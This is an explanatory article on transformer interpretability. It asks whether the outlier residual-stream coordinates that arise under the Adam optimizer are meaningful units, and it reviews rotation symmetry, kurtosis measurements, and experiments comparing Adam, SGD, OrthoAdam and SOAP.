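# Whether the residual-stream coordinates singled out by the Adam optimizer are meaningful units for interpretability

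## The residual stream, its arbitrary axes, and four claims about a coordinate

Nearly all current large language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. The vector starts as a learned embedding of the token, every layer adds to it, and a final matrix turns the result into scores for the next token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

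Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a transformer represent. The simplest thing to study in the residual stream is a single entry, or coordinate. One can record its value over many texts, look at what makes it large, and label it. This may not make sense, because the transformer architecture gives almost no reason for a coordinate to differ from any other direction. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately, and in those models some coordinates behave very differently from an arbitrary direction. These coordinates may carry meaning, or they may be by-products of training.

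### Reading, writing and rotating

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers exchange information. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward blocks) work on each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream by multiplying its vector x by a weight matrix W. They then compute an output a from Wx, multiply it by another matrix V, and write to the stream by adding Va. Attention layers read this way with separate matrices for queries, keys and values. The token embedding only writes to the stream, and the final matrix only reads from it.

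So every part of the network reaches x through a matrix multiplication. Now take a rotation R, meaning a d × d matrix with RᵀR = I, where d is the number of coordinates. Replace every residual vector x by x′ = Rx, and change the weights to match:

W′ = WRᵀ for every reading matrix, V′ = RV for every writing matrix.

The layer receives the same input as before, because the rotation cancels:

W′x′ = WRᵀRx = Wx.

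It therefore computes the same output a. What it adds to the stream is V′a = RVa, and the new stream is

x′ + V′a = Rx + RVa = R(x + Va),

which is the old stream, rotated. The same argument carries through the next layer and the one after, and at the end the last reading matrix cancels the rotation again. Every next-token score comes out as it did before, although every coordinate now holds a different number. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this as a theorem, and Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write it out for each matrix of a standard transformer. A single R has to serve the whole network, since the stream adds up vectors from different layers, and the sum only works if all of them use the same axes.

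Transformers normalize the vector before each layer uses it. RMSNorm divides x by its root-mean-square size, ‖x‖/√d. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the symmetry survives. Without normalization, the symmetry would be larger, because any invertible matrix could replace R. LayerNorm, an older operation, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this step distinguishes one direction, the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1).

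LayerNorm's lack of exact rotation symmetry matters little in practice. Ashkboos and colleagues convert a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model by moving the mean subtraction and the learned per-coordinate scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, which makes the symmetry exact again. Gong and colleagues tested the unconverted case on a small, randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters. One shared rotation left the next-token probabilities essentially unchanged with RMSNorm and changed them very little with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed them considerably more, as expected.

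The symmetry also has a practical use in large trained models. *SliceGPT* compresses a model by rotating the residual stream onto its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and deleting the least important ones. The rotation alone does not change the model's predictions, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion. For Llama-2 70B, the method removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the original performance on zero-shot tasks.

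### A feature on arbitrary axes

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for instance that the text is in French. Features are usually assumed to correspond to directions, meaning that the model represents a feature by adding a unit vector u, multiplied by some strength s, to the stream. If the axes are arbitrary, u has no particular relation to them and can be treated as random. The squares of u's d entries sum to 1, and no coordinate is favored, so each squared entry is 1/d on average and a typical entry has size about 1/√d. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) takes this even spread as the expected result when nothing singles out the axes.

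With 4,096 coordinates, 1/√d is 1/64, so a feature of strength 10 moves each coordinate by about 0.16. If 100 features of strength 10 are active at one token, in unrelated directions, a typical coordinate has a magnitude of around 10 × √100 / 64 ≈ 1.6. Any one feature accounts for about a tenth of that, so reading the coordinate alone reveals very little about any of them.

Mixtures are also to be expected because the model may represent more features than the stream has coordinates, an arrangement known as superposition. In that case, no choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate. An MLP layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has coordinates, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many units as coordinates have written to the stream.

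### Why the units inside an MLP are different

The units inside an MLP layer, called MLP neurons, do have axes that the architecture fixes. The layer computes a = σ(Wx), where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two units have inputs (1, −1), ReLU returns (1, 0). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (0, −1.41), and ReLU returns (0, 0). The old output (1, 0) would be (0.71, −0.71) in the new axes, so the rotated layer computes a different function. In general, no linear change to the surrounding weights can correct this. An MLP neuron is therefore a real unit of the computation in a way that a residual coordinate is not.

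A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 for cases where some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function, encourages features to line up with the axes. On that definition, only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis, and looking at individual "neurons" in the residual stream does not really make sense. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* then reported a 200-million-parameter model whose residual axes were plainly not arbitrary, though its architecture gave no good reason for it, so the definition has to cover training as well.

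Basis alignment is the observed tendency of activations to concentrate on the axes. A privileged basis may or may not produce it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features often fail to line up even with axes that an activation function has made special. They treat a privileged basis only as the minimal condition under which it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable.

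### Gradient descent rotates with the weights, Adam does not

Since the forward computation ignores the axes, training is the obvious place to look for a preference. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a reading matrix W. In the rotated model, where W′ = WRᵀ, the chain rule gives the gradient G′ = GRᵀ. A gradient-descent step with learning rate η is then

W′ − ηG′ = WRᵀ − ηGRᵀ = (W − ηG)Rᵀ.

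The updated weights are the rotated copy of the original model's weights after its own step. The same holds for writing matrices, with R on the left, and so it holds after any number of steps. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that two networks that differ only by such a rotation produce the same outputs at every step if they train with stochastic gradient descent on the same data in the same order. When the random initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, as they normally do, gradient descent makes each rotated version of the final model exactly as likely as the model itself (leaving aside LayerNorm's small effect), so no coordinate can be special on average over random seeds.

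Adam, by contrast, keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of the squared gradient for every weight, and it moves the weight by the first divided by the square root of the second. On the first step, after Adam corrects for the averages starting at zero, this equals g/(|g| + ε), where g is the gradient for that weight and ε is a tiny constant. The result is close to +1 or −1 whatever the size of g.

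Suppose two weights have gradient (3, 4). Apart from a minus sign that both methods share, gradient descent moves along (3, 4), while Adam's first step points along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam's first step points along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. The loss and the starting point are the same, but the two Adam steps differ in direction by about 8 degrees and in length by a factor of 1.4. With many weights, if the entries of the gradient are spread like draws from a Gaussian, the angle between the gradient and Adam's first step is about 37 degrees. The angle is zero if the gradient lies along an axis.

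As in the MLP layer, the cause is a nonlinear operation, here squaring, that acts on each entry separately and does not commute with rotation. For example, the rotation that takes (3, 4) to (5, 0) does not take the squared entries (9, 16) to (25, 0). Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves more generally that no update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry respects rotations. Singh also tested the effect by training "twins" on addition modulo 47. These were two copies of a small transformer that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation of their weights. After one Adam step, the twins' outputs differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of two copies separated by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the product of query and key weights differed by 56% between the twins. Under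 stochastic gradient descent, the twins continued to match, up to numerical noise. Singh applied the rotation to the space of queries and keys inside the attention heads, not to the residual stream, but the algebra is the same.

Adam rescales each weight separately, and this affects the residual stream because each entry of a reading matrix W connects one residual coordinate to one unit of a layer. Each column of W therefore belongs to a single coordinate, as does each row of a writing matrix V, so Adam's rescaling follows the axes in which the computer stores the stream. This influence stops when training stops. A finished model has full rotation symmetry whichever optimizer produced it, so anyone can rotate an Adam-trained model without changing its predictions. Any preference Adam leaves for the stored axes would show in how the activations lie relative to them, not in the model's outputs.

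*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the whole parameter space made Adam perform worse in every setting tested, and that rotating within each layer did less harm. Rotating the whole space mixes weights from across the network, which is a much larger change than rotating the axes of the residual stream. The result is good evidence that Adam benefits from the axes in which the weights are stored, but not that a residual coordinate means anything.

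Adam does keep part of the symmetry, because it is equivariant under signed permutations, the rotations and reflections that only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. As Singh explains, reordering commutes with squaring entry by entry, and squaring removes the signs. Adam therefore treats the axes differently from other directions but treats all axes alike. If coordinate 317 stands out in one training run, a run from a different random seed is just as likely to produce the same behaviour in coordinate 52, with the opposite sign. LayerNorm slightly breaks the sign symmetry, because subtracting the mean commutes with reordering but not with flipping a single sign. For most purposes, the index and sign of a coordinate are arbitrary and depend on the seed, so anyone who compares two models has to match up their coordinates first.

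### Four claims about a coordinate

When someone says that a residual coordinate is meaningful, they may be asserting any of four things:

1. The coordinate's statistics differ from those of a random direction.
2. Its value tracks a property that one can name, such as whether the token is a plural noun.
3. It tracks that property better than random directions do.
4. Later layers use the coordinate for that property.

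Each of these claims needs its own evidence. To show that a coordinate has unusual statistics, it is enough to collect activations, measure their distribution along the axes, and measure it again after a random rotation. This procedure ignores the content of the text, so it cannot establish meaning. A coordinate that sits at 50 for every token while the others hover around 1 is very unusual, but it does not distinguish between tokens. A coordinate may also produce rare extreme values because several unrelated features load on it, in which case it tracks no single property. Adam's treatment of the axes could produce either pattern without any pressure towards one feature per coordinate.

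To test whether a coordinate tracks a property, a researcher labels tokens, for example by marking which are plural nouns, and checks whether the coordinate separates them. Almost any direction will separate them slightly. By the 1/√d argument, a feature typically has a small component on every coordinate, and with enough tokens even a small component produces a statistically significant result. Among 4,096 coordinates on arbitrary axes, the largest component of a given feature is nearly four times the typical size, so a researcher who searches thousands of coordinates against hundreds of properties will find some impressive matches by chance. A random-direction control accounts for this by running the same search over the same number of random directions and comparing the best matches. The control also guards against mistaking the coordinates for the interpretable axes. According to Neel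 Nanda's glossary of the field, quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an interpretable set of axes may exist without being the standard one. In that case the coordinates would pick up real features weakly, while other directions would pick them up far better.

Even a coordinate that tracks a property better than random directions do may have no role in the computation. Elhage and colleagues note that information written to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a coordinate can go on tracking a property after later layers have stopped using it. Showing that the model uses the coordinate requires changing it and observing the effect on the output. This test can also mislead when the coordinate is very large. Suppose one coordinate holds half of the squared length of x. Setting it to zero shrinks the length by a factor of 1.4, and since normalization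 divides by the length, every other coordinate reaches the next layer 1.4 times larger. The model's predictions may well collapse, regardless of what the coordinate represented, if anything. The claim about plural nouns therefore requires that the change damage the handling of plural nouns in particular, and do more damage than equally large changes along random directions.

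## Anthropic's 200-million-parameter model, where the axes were not arbitrary

The question of why some residual coordinates stand out came from work on saving memory. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large language models with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers. Their integers run from −127 to 127, so the simplest method divides a vector by its largest absolute value, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If one entry is huge, the small entries lose most of their precision. The accompanying blog post, *llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022), gives a row of ten numbers in which the largest in absolute value is −67 and most of the others are smaller than 0.6. One integer step is then worth 67/127, or about 0.53, so −0.23 becomes 0 and −0.29 becomes −0.53.

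In large models, outlier values were common but confined to a few coordinates. A transformer with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 of them across all its layers on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates. They were up to 20 times larger than the values in other coordinates. (Dettmers calls a coordinate a "feature", so his "emergent features" are what this text calls outlier coordinates.) Keeping those six coordinates in 16 bits and the rest in 8 restored the model's full performance. The threshold for an outlier, an absolute value of 6, also came from this engineering problem, because the model stopped losing quality once every coordinate that reached 6 was kept in 16 bits.

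The models clearly depended on these coordinates. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. The control is weak, because replacing a 60 with zero is a far larger change than replacing a 0.3 with zero. One proposal, from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, is that the outliers in the last layer produce a default prediction of frequent words.

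None of this explains why the large values fall on single coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, a feature of strength 60 in a stream of 4,096 coordinates would contribute about 1 to each. The 2023 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic therefore separates the question of what the outliers represent from the question of why they line up with the axes, and its experiments address only the second.

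### Counting outliers and measuring kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues used a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual coordinates. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted, in each layer, the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates, or 2 to 5% of the stream, and the number grew through the layers.

That is many more than Dettmers and colleagues found at a similar size, but their criterion was stricter. They counted a coordinate only if it was an outlier in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens, limits they set so that their 125-million-parameter model would have exactly one. Under the Anthropic criterion, one token in 131,072 is enough. Even so, chance does not explain the count. If all 168 million values in a layer were independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, one would expect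 about 0.3 of them to exceed 6. The scale of a real residual stream need not be 1, though, so Elhage and colleagues had to check separately that 6 picked out the extreme tails in their models.

To avoid tuning a threshold, they turned to kurtosis. For one token's residual vector x, with d coordinates and mean m, it is

K = [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − m)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − m)²]².

They computed K for many tokens and averaged the results. Multiplying x by a constant does not change K, so a layer does not score higher just because its activations are larger.

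They argue that K should average 3 if nothing favors the axes. In that case, each feature has a random direction, which can be drawn by taking d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the vector to length 1. The entries of each direction are therefore Gaussian up to scale. The residual vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength. A sum of scaled Gaussians is also Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

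K was far higher than 3 across the layers. When Elhage and colleagues applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, K fell to almost exactly 3. This drop confirms that the measure works, but it isn't evidence about the model, because a random rotation gives any vector a random direction, however uneven its coordinates. The expected K for a random direction (leaving out the mean) is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates.

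A K of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that if feature strengths followed a Gaussian, K would be 3 even if every feature had its own coordinate. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most tokens. K can also fall below 3 on meaningful axes. It would be 1 if every coordinate held the answer to a yes-or-no question as +1 or −1, with the answers split evenly.

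A high value has a limitation of its own, which is more serious for anyone who wants to interpret coordinates. Take 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 are draws from a standard normal distribution and one equals 50. Leaving out the mean, which hardly matters here, the average fourth power is

(999 × 3 + 50⁴)/1000 ≈ 6,253,

and the average square is

(999 × 1 + 50²)/1000 ≈ 3.5.

So K ≈ 6,253/3.5² ≈ 511, but without the coordinate at 50, K returns to 3. The other 999 coordinates are ordinary, and no score computed over all 1,000 would reveal this. The overall score would also barely change if those 999 did favor their axes. With heavy tails and a kurtosis of 6 among themselves, they would raise it from 510.7 to 511.0.

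A coordinate that holds a share s of the vector's squared length adds about s²d to K. One coordinate at 20 times the typical size of the others, the upper end of what Dettmers and colleagues reported, gives K ≈ 74 in a stream of 1,280. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 81 in a model with 160 million parameters, close in size to Anthropic's, and attributes it to an outlier in a fixed coordinate. Anthropic's model had dozens of outlier coordinates per layer, so its score probably did not come from a single one. But Elhage and colleagues do not report the kurtosis of the remaining coordinates, so more than 1,200 of the 1,280 could be no different from random directions despite the high score.

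### Normalization and rounding errors

Something in the model or its training had to single out the axes. LayerNorm was the first candidate because it depends slightly on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a form of RMSNorm instead. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

The second suspected cause was floating-point rounding, which Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein proposed. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the usual 16-bit format, neighboring numbers near 60 are about 0.03 apart, so adding 0.01 to 60 gives 60. If a large feature shared a coordinate with small ones, rounding would erase part of the small features, so a model might do better to give the large feature its own coordinate.

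Elhage and colleagues first tested this on a finished model by applying one shared random rotation to all its matrices, so any change in its predictions had to come from rounding. The rotated models were slightly worse on average, but the differences were tiny next to the test loss of about 3.02 and much smaller than the variation between random seeds. The finished model therefore gains nothing noticeable from its particular axes. Its outliers may still be useful, because the rotation also turns the matrices that read them, so the model uses those directions as it did before.

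### Rotations during training

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations built in.

In the shared-rotation model, every layer read from and wrote to the stream through the same rotation R. A layer read z = Rx instead of x and wrote back RᵀVa instead of Va, so the stream and the layers used different axes. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of z the "computation basis". The weight matrices are expressed in this basis, so each column of a reading matrix corresponds to one coordinate of z and not to any single coordinate of x.

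In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own random rotation, so no two matrices shared axes with each other or with the stream. After slight differences early in training, both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, but their kurtosis differed.

| Model | Along the stream's own axes | Along the axes in which the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | far above 3 | the same axes |
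| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as heavy-tailed as the baseline |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly heavy-tailed, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model (second row), a layer's write changes z to R(x + RᵀVa) = z + Va, which is how an ordinary transformer updates its stream. As long as the normalization ignores the axes, the model is therefore an ordinary transformer written in terms of z, and in exact arithmetic it would also train like one, so outliers in z are no surprise. The rounding happens in a different place, however, because the computer adds up the layers' outputs in the coordinates of x. If rounding in those additions were the reason large features get their own coordinates, the outliers should have appeared in x, and they did not. Elhage and colleagues count this as strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis, which seems right.

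The third row shows that a layer on its own produces little alignment, even though its weights still have axes and Adam still treats those axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the outliers emerge when all layers operate in the same axes and end up "colluding", but they do not work out how. One possible mechanism is that layers reinforce large values in the same coordinate. In the baseline model, column 317 of every reading matrix and row 317 of every writing matrix correspond to the same residual-stream coordinate. When an early layer writes a large value there, all later layers receive it in the same column and can add to it. When the layers are rotated independently, a value of 20 on one axis of a layer's output reaches the next layer as roughly 20/√1280 ≈ 0.56 on each of its axes. No column stands out, and Adam's preference for single axes in one matrix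 cannot build on its preference in another.

Observations on other models fit the idea of accumulation across layers. Dettmers reports in a blog post that outliers shift between coordinates from layer to layer in models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters. Between 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, they occupy the same coordinate in 60% of layers, and at around 6.7 billion they do so in all layers. He warns that the claims in the post are less robust than those in the paper. In the much smaller models of *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, too, one coordinate was the largest outlier in 54% of layers at 160 million parameters and in 92% at 290 million.

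### The case against Adam

After Elhage and colleagues set aside LayerNorm and rounding, Adam was the strongest basis-dependent operation they knew of. The shared-rotation result also points to Adam, since the outliers followed the axes in which the weights are stored, which are the axes Adam works in. But this is an argument by elimination, and Elhage and colleagues say they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam". They allow for another, unidentified mechanism, and all of their evidence comes from models trained in the same way. The direct test is to change the optimizer. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tried stochastic gradient descent, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tried a version of Adam that computes its steps in randomly rotated axes.

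Elhage and colleagues also conclude that the preference for the standard axes is a side effect of training and that transformers do not need it. The equal losses support this for the residual stream. They are consistent with *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, where Adam did worse after a much larger change, a rotation of the whole parameter space.

The equal losses show only that a model can do without outliers that lie on the axes. It might still need a few very large directions. If the independent-rotations model had such a direction at some oblique angle, the kurtosis of its stream would still be 3, because K is 3 for any vector that points in a random direction. The paper does not measure how much of the vector's length lies along its few largest directions, which would show whether the model had any that were very large.

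The paper establishes the first of the four claims one can make about a coordinate, that its statistics differ from those of a random direction, but only for the outliers. Elhage and colleagues did not compare any coordinate with a property of the input, so they did not test the second and third claims. On the fourth, the ablations by Dettmers and colleagues show that later layers depend on the outliers, but not what those layers use them for.

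### The coordinates that are not outliers

Most of the stream's coordinates are ordinary, and together they hold most of its variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much the activations vary from token to token in several models. The largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average and the top five for about 19%, with a range of 4 to 31% across models. An interpretability researcher who goes through coordinates one by one will mostly be looking at the ordinary ones, which hold the other four-fifths.

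The obvious check is to delete the outlier coordinates and compute the kurtosis of the rest. This measurement does not seem to have been published, although it may exist in an appendix. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, an informal post by the AI safety company Conjecture, presents histograms of residual values in GPT-2 medium and describes them as nearly Gaussian apart from a few extreme outliers. Several commenters disagreed, and one found that exponential tails fitted some of the curves better even with the outliers ignored. The histograms cannot settle the question because they pool many tokens and coordinates. If some coordinates vary more than others, the pooled distribution has heavy tails even when each coordinate is Gaussian.

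The more recent *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with 512 residual coordinates, each trained from a different random seed. For each pair, it fitted the rotation that best maps one model's residual activations onto the other's. If training with Adam tended to give each feature its own coordinate, and the seeds learned the same features, the best rotation should only reorder coordinates and flip signs, because Adam has no preference among the axes or between their two signs.

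McCann found nothing like that. Measuring the distance between two matrices as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries, a random rotation of 512 coordinates lies about 32.0 from the identity matrix. The fitted rotations were 31.99 from it on average. The nearest pure reordering was 29.6 from them, and McCann attributes this small improvement to the search, which will always find a reordering that fits a random matrix slightly better. If the seeds had matched coordinate by coordinate and the search had ignored signs, about half of the coordinates would still have lined up, and the distance would have been about 23. A few matching outliers would hardly change the distance, so the test mostly shows whether ordinary coordinates match.

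McCann's preprint calls for some caution because it is the work of a single independent researcher and because the fitted rotation carries over the broad shape of the activations but not every feature. McCann compared individual features using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. After rotation, a feature's strength in one model correlated with its strength in another at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average. Features that differ between seeds could favor the axes in each model without making the fitted rotation a reordering of the axes.

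Another of his results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Without any rotation applied, autoencoders trained separately on each seed ended up with nearly the same directions, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between best matches at intermediate layers. If the streams differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions should have a cosine of around 0.16. McCann argues that the usual comparison of directions is misleading. The autoencoders may also have started from the same random directions and moved little, in which case the fitted rotations would be unaffected. On balance, his results are moderate evidence that the ordinary coordinates are close to arbitrary in one small model. Saying more would require the missing kurtosis measurement, on this model and on larger ones.

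## Matched models trained with Adam, SGD, OrthoAdam and SOAP

Suppose two models have the same architecture and training data but different optimizers. If only the Adam-trained model forms outliers, and the other predicts text just as well, transformers don't need outliers. This is the main argument for calling them a training artifact.

### Gradient descent instead of Adam

Two researchers writing on LessWrong trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. With momentum, each step follows a running average of recent gradients. Averaging is linear, so momentum preserves the rotation symmetry of gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) climbed above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD.

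The SGD result was almost certain in advance. By the symmetry argument, no coordinate can be special on average under SGD, so only an asymmetry in the architecture or code could have produced a high kurtosis. The Adam run is more informative because it shows that switching the optimizer is enough to produce outliers in a model that otherwise has none.

The two models reached the same loss, but SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, which was practical for this tiny model but would not be for a large language model. SGD also neither favors nor avoids the axes. A commenter on the post guesses that a model trained first with Adam and then with SGD would keep its outliers, since SGD does not push features away from the axes.

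### Adam in random axes

*From Attention to Activation*, by Prannay Kaul and colleagues, introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer meant to keep Adam's speed without working in the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Each block of weights gets its own random rotation Q, which stays fixed for the whole run. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g in the usual way.
2. Rotate it: ḡ = Qg.
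3. Update Adam's two running averages with the rotated gradient: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ḡ and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ², where the squaring is entry by entry.
4. Compute Adam's step from these averages, after the usual correction for their starting at zero: s̄ = m/(√v + ε).
5. Rotate the step back, s = Qᵀs̄, and subtract ηs from the weights.

For the earlier example gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step has the direction (1, 1). If OrthoAdam's rotation is a 45-degree turn that sends (3, 4) to (4.95, 0.71), Adam's rule turns the result into (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0, 1.41). OrthoAdam still rescales each entry separately, but the entries are now mixtures of weights. These mixtures differ between blocks, so the layers no longer share a set of favored axes. This is close to the independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues, except that the rotations are inside the optimizer and the finished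 model is an ordinary transformer.

Kaul and colleagues tested OrthoAdam on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and 768 residual coordinates, trained for 40,000 steps on web text. They varied two parts of the architecture as well. The first is the softmax function, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something, and it tends to pick the first token, the only one that every later token can see. Their replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

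weight on token i = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ)).

The weights can now add up to less than 1, so a head can attend to almost nothing. The second part is the normalization. LayerNorm and the usual RMSNorm divide by the vector's size, then multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. Kaul and colleagues also tried an RMSNorm with a single scale for all coordinates.

They computed kurtosis token by token across the coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues did, so arbitrary axes should give a value of 3. In the table, "first-token share" is how often the first token receives the most attention, across all heads and attending tokens. "Largest value" is the largest absolute activation, averaged over layers.

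| Position encoding | Normalization | Optimizer | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis | First-token share | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute, with bias terms | LayerNorm | Adam | ordinary | 26.9 | 291.7 | 33.3% | 1,675.9 |
| absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | ordinary | 26.9 | 263.7 | 30.8% | 1,104.0 |
| none | LayerNorm | Adam | ordinary | 27.4 | 283.3 | 19.7% | 1,478.7 |
| rotary | LayerNorm | Adam | ordinary | 25.6 | 391.9 | 33.6% | 2,577.4 |
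| absolute | LayerNorm | Adam | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 244.7 | 2.2% | 648.6 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | Adam | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 | 2.6% | 628.6 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | Adam | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 2.0% | 432.0 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | RMSProp | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 2.1% | 302.2 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | SGD with momentum, 8× longer | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 1.9% | 17.8 |
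| absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | SGD without momentum, 8× longer | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 1.7% | 13.1 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 2.2% | 43.5 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, one scale | OrthoAdam | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 | 23.1% | 726.4 |
| absolute | RMSNorm, scale per coordinate | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 | 2.5% | 737.2 |
| absolute | LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 | 2.3% | 514.6 |

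With softmax-1 and a single scale, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 140.0 to 3.0 and barely changed perplexity (26.6 to 26.8). RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient, was halfway between Adam and SGD. SGD with momentum had the best perplexity in the table, but it had eight times as much training.

The effect also held in larger models. At 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together reduced the kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0 on tokens after the first, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity to 3,578 in the ordinary model, but only to 13.6 in the model with both changes.

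### Outliers that survive OrthoAdam

In the last three rows of the table, OrthoAdam did not remove the outliers. In the architecture with a scale per coordinate, kurtosis was 380.9 with OrthoAdam and 230.4 with Adam. With LayerNorm, it was 188.4 with OrthoAdam and 244.7 with Adam.

The per-coordinate scales are a good explanation for these two rows. Neighboring weight matrices can absorb the scales in a finished model, but during training the scales are separate parameters. If the scale for coordinate 317 grows, the layer reads that coordinate more strongly without changing how it reads the others. The model has no parameter that does this for an oblique direction. Training with the scales is therefore not symmetric under rotation, whatever the optimizer, so the scales can produce outliers even under SGD, which lacks Adam's preference for the stored axes. Adam can also produce outliers without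 the scales, as the row with kurtosis 140.0 shows.

The row with ordinary softmax (323.0) is harder to explain. A rotation of the stream leaves attention scores unchanged, so softmax cannot favor a residual coordinate. In the longer training runs of Kaul and colleagues, a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax had a kurtosis of 446.4 at the first token and 20.2 at the others, compared with 514.9 and 141.5 for Adam. OrthoAdam therefore removed most of the outliers on ordinary tokens but left the first token almost unchanged. It makes sense that ordinary softmax would give the first token a very large activation, since the heads use that token to absorb spare attention, but this doesn't explain why the activation falls on a coordinate axis.

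A rotation that mixed all 589,824 entries of a 768 × 768 weight matrix would need about 350 billion numbers, so any practical implementation of OrthoAdam has to use something smaller. If it left some weights unmixed across the residual coordinates, Adam's preference for those coordinates would survive there. This explanation is a guess and would need testing.

In a 130-million-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture, OrthoAdam alone had almost no effect. The kurtosis after the first token was 170.0 with one optimizer and 169.5 with the other, and the largest values were 1,627 and 1,629. Two separately trained models rarely agree this closely, so a mix-up in the reporting is possible. Adding softmax-1 to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis to 6.9, but softmax-1 without OrthoAdam gave 181.2, so this architecture seems to need both changes.

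### SOAP and a different kurtosis

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues tested optimizers that compute their rotation from the gradients. For a weight matrix with gradient G, the optimizer Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG. SOAP, a later optimizer, uses the eigenvectors of these averages as axes, runs Adam in that basis and rotates the step back to the original coordinates.

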